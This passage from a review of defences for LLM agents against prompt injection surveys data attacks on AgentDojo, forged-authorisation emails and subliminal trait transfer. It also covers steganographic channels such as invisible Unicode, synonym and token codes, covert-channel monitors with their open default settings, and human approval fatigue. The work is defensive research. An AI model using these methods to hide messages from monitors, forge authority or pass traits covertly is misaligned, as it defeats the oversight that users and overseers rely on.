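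They then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested GPT-5.2 behind several defences. With no added defence, the benchmark's 935 ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the data attacks.

| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a classifier | 50.0% | |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews actions | 45.4% | |
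| IsolateGPT, which plans before it reads | 40.7% | |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | |
| CaMeL with policies | 23.1% | |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with policies, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the ordinary injections and none of the data attacks. CaMeL's normal mode did poorly because of a programming error that dropped the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value. Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent could complete only about 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with 83 without a defence. Choi and colleagues attribute the loss to strict mode's tracking of data. An agent that fails more than half the tasks it could otherwise do is hard to recommend for general use, though it may suit a narrow job with carefully written policies.

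A filter designed for this attack would have to remove characters that resemble the punctuation between fields. Choi and colleagues removed quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. On JSON data, the attack success rate fell to 3% or less, but the models' accuracy on harmless questions also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72%. Web addresses and file paths need those characters too.

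Random suffixes on field names add much less overhead. The harness renames "sender" to something the attacker can't predict and tells the model to trust only fields with the right suffix. This worked when the agent needed one particular field. It often failed when the agent processed a whole list, such as when adding up transactions, because the model included the forged item despite its wrong suffix.

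### Why deleting commands leaves the harmful part

If text forges the author of a comment, software can look up the real author in the record the harness received, without asking a model. A false value in a field that strangers are supposed to fill is harder to deal with. Suppose the user wants the agent to pay the account given in a landlord's notice. A filter that deletes the account number prevents the payment, and one that keeps it would also pass on an attacker's number. If the real and fake notices differ only in those digits, the text-only bound applies to the filter as it does to any other reader of text.

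The same goes for a file name in a bug report that falsely blames a security check for the crash. The claim is harmful because it is false, which the sentence's grammar doesn't show.

In one test by Das and colleagues, which used questions about computer code, the first version of CommandSans lowered the attack success rate only from 35.5% to 35.0%. The filter had correctly removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

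*PARSE* (2026) points to another difficulty, which is that attacks in professional documents can imitate authoritative language. Legal and financial texts legitimately state what people "shall" do, so a filter that removes such language may damage honest documents, while one that ignores it may miss the attack. *PARSE* only hypothesizes that CommandSans could raise false alarms on such documents, since nobody had tested CommandSans on them.

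### Whether a blocked action can always look legitimate

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that better filters can't close this gap. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, which depend on the sender, the receiver, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. The same test results may properly go to a patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer.

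Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply this to actions. An email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if that is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false. An attacker who knows which conditions would make an action appropriate can claim that they are met.

One study tested Prompt Guard and its successor on 4,200 pairs of generated business emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, only one email claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 respectively at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The claim was false because the user's request hadn't authorised a reply, but the classifiers saw only the email. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to them, although such classifiers normally work without seeing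 the user's request.

In a second experiment, an attacking model revised its emails after each failure, with up to 15 attempts in each of three parallel runs. It got an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, up from 0.67% with unrevised emails. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user. The assistant had no filter in front of it and was instructed not to ask the user before sending. Any sent email counted as a success, whatever it contained, so the result is better evidence about forged authorisation than about how much damage an attacker could do.

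Their formal argument takes the text-only bound for identical genuine and forged texts and extends it to everything the agent observes, including the results of any checks. If an attacker makes a situation where an action is inappropriate look the same as one where it is appropriate, the agent must act equally often in both, so it will sometimes act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should.

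Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. They argue informally that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. This is plausible for an assistant with broad discretion over email, but much less so for a payment agent that takes account numbers only from the company's vendor records, because no wording in an email can add an account to those records.

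The two errors can also differ greatly in how much harm they do. An agent that never adds accounts to a release list in response to a bug report will occasionally refuse a stranger who deserved to be added, but a maintainer can add that person later. A fixed rule is a good choice here, even though it blocks some legitimate requests.

Despite these limits, filters that delete text sparingly can stop many attacks with little loss of utility. Wang, Chen and colleagues concede that the most sophisticated attacks may defeat DataFilter, but across several benchmarks it lowered attack success from over 40% to about 2% and utility by about 1%. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a detector that leaves an agent able to complete only 7% of its tasks reduces utility too much to be defended in the same way.

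How much a filter helps depends on the model it protects. The largest improvements came with GPT-4o, which followed over a third of the standard injections. GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of a similar set without a filter, which leaves almost no successful attacks for a filter to prevent. Current evidence suggests that filters help most when weaker models face mass-produced attacks. They help less with strong models, for which the remaining danger comes from tailored attacks and false data. In either case, adding a filter is not a reason to relax the harness's policy on what the agent may do.

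A clear statement from the user can help more than cleaning the text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague made one request the user had authorised and another that involved writing to an outsider. None of the emails were forged, but GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 threads and GPT-5.4 in 34. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the figures fell to 12 and 0. A harness could enforce the same rule by checking the recipient's address before sending a message.

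## Information hidden in wording, order and formatting

A filter works on what a passage means, so it can miss steganography, which is hiding a message in the wording, order or spacing of ordinary text.

Suppose a model reads a stranger's bug report and writes a one-page summary for the agent that will edit the code. Even if every sentence must be accurate, an attacker who controls the model can still choose which synonyms to use, how to order the files and which details to leave out.

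### How much an accurate summary can carry

Unicode includes characters with no visible shape. In a test reported in *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid eight bits in a response by inserting one invisible character for each 0 and a different one for each 1 before the final punctuation mark. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists related tricks, such as Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones and extra spaces between words. An attacker can hide a message of any length this way unless something limits the length of the text.

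Visible choices can carry information too. If a summary has forty places where the writer can freely use either of two synonyms, such as "fails" or "breaks", it has 2⁴⁰ possible versions and can carry 40 bits. An eight-digit account number needs only 27. The other rows below use the same formula.

| What the writer can choose | Possible versions | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of two synonyms, in forty places | 1.1 trillion | 40.0 |
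| The order of ten file names | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Three extra digits in a measured time | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Which five of twenty true facts to report | 15,504 | 13.9 |
| All of these, chosen independently | 6 × 10²⁵ | 85.7 |

Real sentences usually offer fewer free synonyms than this. Dimgba and Williams required, among other conditions, that each substitute word leave the text's length in tokens unchanged. Of their 160 responses, 52 had no suitable place for a substitution, and the rest carried only one to four bits each.

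A model can hide far more if it chooses its tokens to encode a secret as it writes. In a second method that Dimgba and Williams tested, the encoder takes the eight most probable next tokens at each step and uses a secret key to split them into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. It then picks a token from the group that matches the next secret bit. This hides one bit per token, or about 250 bits in a 250-token response. A free choice among all eight tokens would carry three bits per token.

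### A receiver that knows the code

An accomplice needs the right information to decode a hidden message. To read the synonym code, Dimgba and Williams' receiver needs the list of word pairs, the positions in use and the meaning of each choice. To read the token code, it needs the source model, its tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the original prompt, the secret seed and the rules for choosing tokens. The researchers gave their receiver all of this and did not count what it would take to agree on it.

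A clean context shares no code with the attacker, so it is much less able to decode a hidden message than an accomplice who already knows the code. The attacker would have to send the codebook along with the message, plus a request to use it, and that request would itself be an ordinary injected instruction.

Public codes are an exception, because a model may have learned them in training. Metere cites demonstrations in which attackers hid instructions to language models in Unicode "tag" characters, an invisible copy of the ordinary alphabet. A person reading the handoff on a screen sees nothing unusual, but the model receives the characters.

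If the receiver runs the same underlying model as the sender, it has one of the things it needs to read the token code, because it could reproduce the sender's probabilities. It would still lack the seed and the prompt. In principle, two copies of a model might arrive at the same code without agreeing on one, because they would make similar guesses, but a clean copy has no reason to look for a message.

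### An observer outside the system

An attacker who reads the agent's public output is a much better receiver than the clean agent, because the attacker chose the code and knows when to look for it. The clean agent only has to pass the text along.

The type-directed bug fixer lets its reading model explore a copy of the project. If a summarising model had the same access to private code, a malicious report could include instructions to find a password there and encode it in the summary's choice of synonyms. The clean agent might then paste the summary into a public reply, where the attacker could decode the password. A password of six random letters and digits carries 35.7 bits, which fits within forty synonym choices.

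This attack works only if the reading context contains a secret and the reader's wording reaches the public. A reader that sees only the stranger's own report has no secret to send. If the reader needs to see private code, the harness can keep the reader's wording out of public messages and have the clean agent write the reply. The clean agent would then choose its own synonyms, although it might repeat the reader's selection of facts.

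### Traits that pass through training data

Text can also influence a model that doesn't decode any hidden message in it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the best-known evidence, an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student picked owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning and found that harmful behaviour could spread the same way.

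Gisler and colleagues tested a setup closer to a handoff, in which a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects. Another model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training a student on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effects for elephants and wolves were below three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. No people checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning, so the checking model may have missed subtle changes.

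Summaries can also carry traits, but some traits transfer much more than others. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), training on summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost 100% of the time and a preference for giraffes not at all.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it comes from LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt: one student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% when there was no system prompt.

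Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this account. After they tuned the learning rate for each set-up, the student trained with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full training on the same data. Full training could also transmit the preference, but needed far more examples. The effect is therefore not just an artifact, though its size varies greatly. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that it depends on the trait, the task and the model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reported the transmission of more serious behaviour, including a backdoor, but also found the effect sensitive to the set-up.

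Transmission is much stronger when teacher and student are the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students. Among those whose preference rose above that of every control, the median rise was 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to parts of the signal that are specific to each model's internal workings.

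Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in three small Pythia models and 5 to 36% in four OLMo models.

All of these experiments change the student's weights. Gisler and colleagues, for instance, trained on 10,000 examples ten times. A model in a clean context reads a single handoff with its weights fixed, so the results apply directly only if a company saves its handoffs and later trains a model on them. They still suggest that checking the meaning of a text can miss signals that affect a model.

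### Influence through context alone

The best evidence without training comes from Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*. They put an irrelevant passage before a question and varied details such as the wording of each sentence. If p is the probability that the model answers yes, they measured the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and found that the effects of the details roughly add up:

log-odds ≈ β + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L).

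Here L is the number of details that can vary, sᵢ is the option chosen for the ith detail, and βᵢ(sᵢ) is that option's estimated effect. The researchers estimated the effects from thousands of random versions, then combined the options whose effects were in the same direction.

In one example, a six-sentence passage about a woman walking along a path was followed by the question of whether it is right to cause one harm if this prevents five greater harms. The model Qwen3-8B answered yes with a probability of 6% after the original passage and 99.93% after a paraphrase. The log-odds rose by about 10, so each reworded sentence multiplied the odds of a yes by about five on average.

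The method also worked on commercial models that reason before answering.

| Model | What varied | Answer measured | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A list of ten animals | It is conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A list of ten animals | It prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typing errors in a story | One harm is right if it prevents five | 31% | 87% |
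| GPT-5.6 Sol | A list of ten themes | One harm is not right, even to prevent five | 8% | 76% |

These questions had only two permitted answers, and nothing else in the prompt helped the model choose. For most of the commercial tests, the researchers also picked questions on which the model was undecided. An agent deciding whether to delete a security check can read the code and run tests, which should make irrelevant wording matter less. Boix-Adsera and Tessler didn't test tool calls, so it is unknown how large the danger is for agents.

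To use this method against a handoff, an attacker would have to find effective wording, which took thousands of queries in these experiments, and then get the reading model to reproduce it. The second step may be easy, since the hijacked reader in *Twin Agent* copied a planted hint word for word every time.

An attacker has an advantage if they can practise on the model used in the clean context. Using a different or secret model helps only partly, because most pairs of models that Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested responded in the same direction, especially pairs from the same family. Lists of animals transferred well between models, but only some of the paraphrases did.

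Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether such an influence can pass from agent to agent. They tried every number from 000 to 999 to find which ones made a model favour a particular animal. For one model, 613 was linked to lions. They then told the first of six agents to love the number and spread that preference. Each agent passed a message to the next. They excluded any conversation that mentioned the animal.

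The second agent named lions 24.7 times as often after a conversation about the most effective number as after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent named them 6.3 times as often. The effect was still statistically significant at the end of the chain for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. In a chain of three agents answering questions about common misconceptions, scores after the best and worst numbers differed by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. An explicit instruction to behave badly lowered a single agent's score by 15.3 points.

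Weckbecker and colleagues note that the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model. An agent running on a different model might repeat 613 without favoring lions any more than usual. These links are also hard to measure. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that results can change when one model stores a number as a single token and another splits it into several.

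### Rebuilding a handoff in a standard form

Software can close many hidden channels by keeping the content of a handoff and regenerating its wording, order and formatting. Each method below removes a different kind of choice from the sender.

- A fixed character set removes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones.
- A canonical order, such as alphabetical order for file names, removes any message in the sender's order.
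- Rounding removes the digits below a chosen step.
- Paraphrasing by a separate model replaces the sender's choice of words.

Each method can also delete something the task needs. Unicode can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and cleaning software commonly converts both into the same form. If exports crash only when a file name uses the two-character form, the cleaned report loses the detail that explains the bug. Sorting could put the steps for reproducing the crash in the wrong order.

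An attacker can still hide information in the digits that rounding keeps. Metere's monitor reduces each colour value in an image from 256 levels to 64, which destroys messages hidden in the two lowest bits. An attacker who knows this can use the third-lowest bit instead. Removing that bit too would change the picture more.

Files have more places to hide information than plain text does, including metadata, comments and unused sections. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's pattern for safely importing data addresses this by converting a complicated file into a simpler format, then verifying the result before it enters the protected system. Software on the protected side can then build a new file from the verified content. For a bug report, the harness could extract the title, steps and error message, then write them into a new document with its own layout. None of the original file's structure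 would reach the clean context, but the extracted text would still be untrusted.

A paraphrasing model has to read that text, so an instruction in it could hijack the model. Metere gives the paraphraser a fixed prompt to treat the text as data, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee protection against injection. If the paraphraser is unavailable, Metere's monitor sends the original text unchanged, but for a handoff, sending nothing would be safer.

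### What the covert-channel monitor leaves open

Metere, who works for the software company Enclawed, built a monitor that combines several of these methods for messages leaving an agent. To test it, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide bits in text, timing, images or sound, along with decoders to recover them. The remaining capacity is the mutual information I(X; Y) between a hidden bit X and the bit Y that the decoder recovers. It is one bit if the hidden bit always survives and zero if the decoder can only guess.

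With every defence switched on, the remaining capacity was zero for 14 of the 15 programs. The other program hid bits in the average brightness of images. The monitor rounds brightness to one of eight levels, which limits this channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. Setting every image to the same brightness would close the channel but make the images much less useful.

The default settings protect much less.

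| Where the bits are hidden | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed with all text defences on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible characters and lookalike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Order of named fields | 100% | 100% |
| Extra spaces or punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Blocks of Base64 | 0% | 100% |

By default, the monitor flags the messages in the last three rows but still sends them, to avoid damaging legitimate text. An administrator who relied on the headline result without changing the settings would leave the synonym channel fully open.

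The zeros also apply only to the codes that Metere tested. The synonym defence replaces known alternatives with one standard choice, so it wouldn't necessarily remove a code based on words missing from its list. Paraphrasing should remove a wider range of codes, but Metere didn't measure it because its output varies and it requires a live model. Even a perfect monitor leaves one bit, since an agent can signal by sending a message or staying silent.

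### Rewriting every message or only suspicious ones

Dimgba and Williams measured how much protection remains when a detector decides which messages to rewrite. They made three altered versions of each of 104 model responses, using the synonym code, the token code and invisible characters. They checked whether the receiver could recover the whole message. Software removed invisible characters in every case, while a small model rewrote the other texts.

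| When the model rewrites | Token messages stopped | Synonym messages stopped | Ordinary responses changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags the text | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a cautious detector flags the text | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriter was equally good in all three conditions, but the cautious detector almost never sent it a synonym message. A better rewriter wouldn't have helped with the messages the detector missed.

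This is a good reason to rewrite every message in a handoff. An agent's public replies may need their exact wording, but a clean context usually doesn't need the reader's phrasing. However, rewriting can introduce errors. The researchers checked how well it preserved ordinary text by having a model compare meanings, which can miss a changed file name or line number. Software could copy those values exactly and let the model rewrite only the sentences around them, though an attacker could then hide information in the values.

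Attackers can also switch codes. In a smaller test on 48 responses, an attacker that changed methods after each failure raised the total bits recovered per round from 10 to 19. The increase wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Models can also learn to get hidden messages past a monitor, so tests with a fixed set of codes may overstate the protection.

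Text may still influence its reader even when a decoder fails to recover a hidden message from it. Dimgba and Williams limit their results to messages that somebody tries to recover from a model's output, and say hidden instructions in incoming text would need a different test.

### What rewriting has to preserve

A rewriter can remove information from the form of a handoff, but it has to keep the meaning. Suppose the handoff can express M different meanings that matter to the task. A faithful rewriter has to produce a different output for each of them, so at least

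log₂ M bits

of capacity remain. A perfect rewriter would reach this limit by always expressing the same meaning in the same way.

In the one-page summary example, such a rewriter could remove the 40 bits in the synonyms, the 21.8 in the order of the files and the 10 in the extra digits. It would keep the 13.9 bits in the choice of five facts and an attacker's account number, because changing either would change the meaning.

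Boix-Adsera and Tessler reworded the text around a list of animals in 15 ways but kept the list. The rewording changed how often the model preferred the number 5 over 7 overall, but each animal's effect stayed almost the same. Paraphrasing is therefore a limited defence, because a rewriter that has to preserve the list also preserves its influence. The harness can drop the list of animals if it is irrelevant to the task, but it has to keep a list the task needs, such as the affected files.

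A hijacked model can mislead a reader without a secret code by choosing which true facts to report. Suppose it reports that the crash happens inside a security check, that the check rejects accented letters and that exports work when the check is off. All of this may be true. If the model leaves out that the check also blocks a known attack, the editing agent may decide to delete the check. Paraphrasing won't restore the missing fact. The harness can limit such omissions by setting the questions before the model reads the untrusted report, including what the check protects against. The model could still lie in its answer, but a missing answer would be noticed.

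## What human review can and cannot catch

A person may know things that a handoff leaves out. The maintainer who wrote the security check knows that it blocks an attack, even if this fact is missing from a summary of the stranger's report. Many products try to use such knowledge by asking the user to approve an agent's riskier actions.

### Where a person can stand

A person can approve the handoff before the clean context reads it, approve the action that follows, or write the handoff themselves.

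| What the person does | What they see | What they can compare it with | What they certify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves the handoff | The fields or summary that the reading model produced | The original report, if the harness shows it | The clean context may rely on this content |
| Approves the action | A tool call and its arguments | The user's request and the call's likely effect | This call may run |
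| Writes the handoff | The report and the code | Their own test of the bug | The note is true, as far as they know |

When a reviewer approves a handoff, they endorse it, and the harness then treats everything in it as trusted. Approving an action is a smaller decision, because the context stays tainted and the approval can cover a single call.

Human review gives the strongest protection when the reviewer writes the handoff themselves. A maintainer who reproduces a reported crash and describes it in their own words has checked the claim, and none of the reporter's wording reaches the clean context. But the maintainer has then done a good part of the agent's job, and a script attached to the report could attack their computer.

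### How often people approve

People who have to approve many requests stop looking closely at them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans.

The 97% alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 720 went outside the agent's restricted environment and would have interrupted the user for approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. If all of its decisions were right, a perfectly attentive person would also have approved 99% of the 720 actions.

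An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier stopped on its own. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

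Anthropic was testing a feature it was about to make the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving, and the 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own code. The classifier's 89% doesn't measure how well it resists an attacker. It missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research built to defeat it, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

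Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allow every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating habitual approval as a preference. It attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and delivery pressure, so a system that learned its rules from past approvals could learn the wrong ones.

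Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers careful about approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. So did 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approval without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The developers reported their own habits, and the survey can't show what causes them.

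Wu and colleagues cite older research, most of it from outside software development, which found that showing a permission request doesn't ensure that the user understands it, that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, and that they monitor automation less closely when they have other work. These studies make approval fatigue unsurprising, but they don't measure how often people miss a hijacked agent.

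### Plain descriptions and standing rules

People did better with short sessions and plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, although no attacker had planted them. People who decided on every action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven. Their approval rates ranged from 21% for a public post announcing that the user was travelling to 88% for an unrequested call to the airport.

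Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. Its 35 members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excess actions that the system referred to them. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the system had already screened the requests. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison, but the number of "ask" rules shows why rules written in advance may leave most decisions for later.

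### Whether people notice a hijacked agent

A prompt shows users that they have a decision to make, but when a hijacked agent returns a misleading summary, they have to notice the problem on their own. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice. Each of 303 participants completed three tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, the agent recommended a malicious software package. Participants could check the agent's work because the tasks included real documents, a working email program and a full code repository.

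The researchers compared three kinds of warning. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Share who noticed something |
| --- | --- |
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupts when the agent's output is suspicious | 25.0% |

With the notice alone, only 2.7% of people could correctly describe the attack. The interrupting alert can appear only after something has recognised the output as suspicious, so its results show how people respond when detection works.

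The alerts helped most when checking was easy. They raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40% for a badly written cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. For a manipulated travel price and a hijacked mailbox, where checking took more work, the share reached only 15%. Some people who missed the attack said the alerts made them feel safer.

Li and colleagues also report that technical experts did worse than other users. With the single notice, 6.8% of experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other users. That gap is too small to support a general claim about experts, and the paper gives two different counts of how many people saw each warning. It is safer to conclude that expertise offered no obvious protection, since none of the experts noticed the malicious package.

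### Checking the handoff for a bug report

Suppose the reading model sends a maintainer this handoff for approval: exports crash on accented file names, the fault is in lines 212 to 230 of the export code, and the fix requires adding the account eve99 to the release list. The maintainer can easily catch the account request because it has nothing to do with the crash and they know that nobody agreed to it.

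The line numbers look equally reasonable whether they are true or false. To check them, the maintainer has to open the code, run the export and trace the crash, which repeats most of the reading model's work. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which is enough time to question a strange account name but not to find the source of a crash.

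A message encoded in the choice of synonyms is even harder to catch, because each word is ordinary and the maintainer has no other version to compare the text with. The harness has to remove invisible characters from the text before showing it to anyone.

Review is weakest when the maintainer sees only a summary written by the model that read the report. If the report hijacked that model, the attacker has also written the summary. Showing the original beside the summary helps the maintainer catch omissions and invented requests, but takes longer to read. The harness should also take each author's name from GitHub's records, because agent data injection can make a stranger's comment look like a maintainer's.

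A maintainer who reviews the finished edit instead of the handoff can see whether the security check has disappeared and can run the program's tests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were also less likely to allow four risky kinds of action, including destructive commands. But 51% of developers found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% struggled with large changes or changes spread over many files. This kind of review therefore works much better for a short edit to one function than for a rewrite of the export system.

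A schema also helps human reviewers. A handoff limited to one category, one file and one line range has no room for a persuasive paragraph, and the maintainer can consider, for each field, what would happen if it were false.

### Asking only when a label requires it

Every unnecessary question uses up the user's attention. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that the agents mostly either asked users often or used automatic reviewers that gave users little insight or control. Labels are another way to decide when to ask.

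In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the harness allows a tool call if the context's labels satisfy the tool's policy. If they don't, a developer can have the harness ask the user for approval instead of blocking the call. When a planted instruction makes the bug-sorting agent try to publish a file of secrets, the user sees the tool's name and the label that failed the policy check. The model can't bypass the approval request, because ordinary software decides when to show it.

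The label doesn't tell the user whether an attack has happened. The same approval request appears when the agent tries to write a fix for an honest bug report. Microsoft describes these approvals as coarse and lists as future work a better explanation of why the user is being asked. According to its documentation, the system now marks the output of unlabelled tools as untrusted, unlike the version announced in May. This is safer, but users will get more approval requests if a developer forgets to label a reliable tool.

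Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measure how many questions remain. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of calls that break the policy and so need approval. Their human load is

Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the tasks that the agent completes,

and a second measure, TCR@k, is the share of tasks that it completes with v(τ) ≤ k. TCR@0 is therefore the share it completes without asking anyone.

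They built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. FIDES enforces policies that its model doesn't know about, so the model may read untrusted text unnecessarily and then need approval for everything it does next. Prudentia's model sees the labels and policies, and has to justify reading a hidden variable before it does so. These are the results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without asking |
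| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, asking before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The difference between FIDES and Prudentia was larger with o4-mini, where FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and Prudentia needed 19.2, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall. On WASP, a test in which agents comment and vote on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals because it never had to read the untrusted posts. The bug report is a harder case because the agent can't choose an edit without learning something from the report.

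### One endorsement or ten approvals

Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

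The user's endorsement covers everything in the email. If an attacker has added an eleventh item, the user has one chance to spot it in the text. If they miss it, the agent will carry it out without asking again. If each action needed separate approval, the eleventh would get its own prompt, but only after ten harmless ones.

The evidence slightly favours the single question for a short email. Claude Code's users scrutinise plans more than individual commands, and Anthropic's testers became less attentive as prompts accumulated. For a long document, the advantage probably disappears because careful reading takes too long. In either case, the harness has to show the user exactly the text the model will read, including anything the email program would hide.

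Kolluri and colleagues didn't offer the corresponding shortcut for secrets. Whether someone may share a private document depends on who will receive it, so Prudentia prompts the user separately for each message.

They tested no human reviewers. Their approval counts come from runs without attacks, and their security claim assumes that a person would stop any harmful call caused by an injection. That assumption is much too optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The policy still guarantees that someone is asked for approval, so its weak point is how well that person judges the call.

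### Approval for one exact call

An approval can also cover more than the user meant. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes letting a user approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. If a maintainer approves edits to the export code for the session, an agent following a planted instruction can use that permission an hour later to remove the security check.

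In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues bind each approval to a single call. The harness fills in every argument before the approver decides, then uses up the approval and sends that exact call in one step. The agent can't change the recipient after the user agrees, and an identical second call needs a new approval. Approval doesn't change the context's label, so approving one message doesn't make the report it was based on trusted.

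The approver in APPA may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The people deploying the system set limits in advance on what the approver can allow, so a tired maintainer could approve a reply to the stranger but not a message containing private code.

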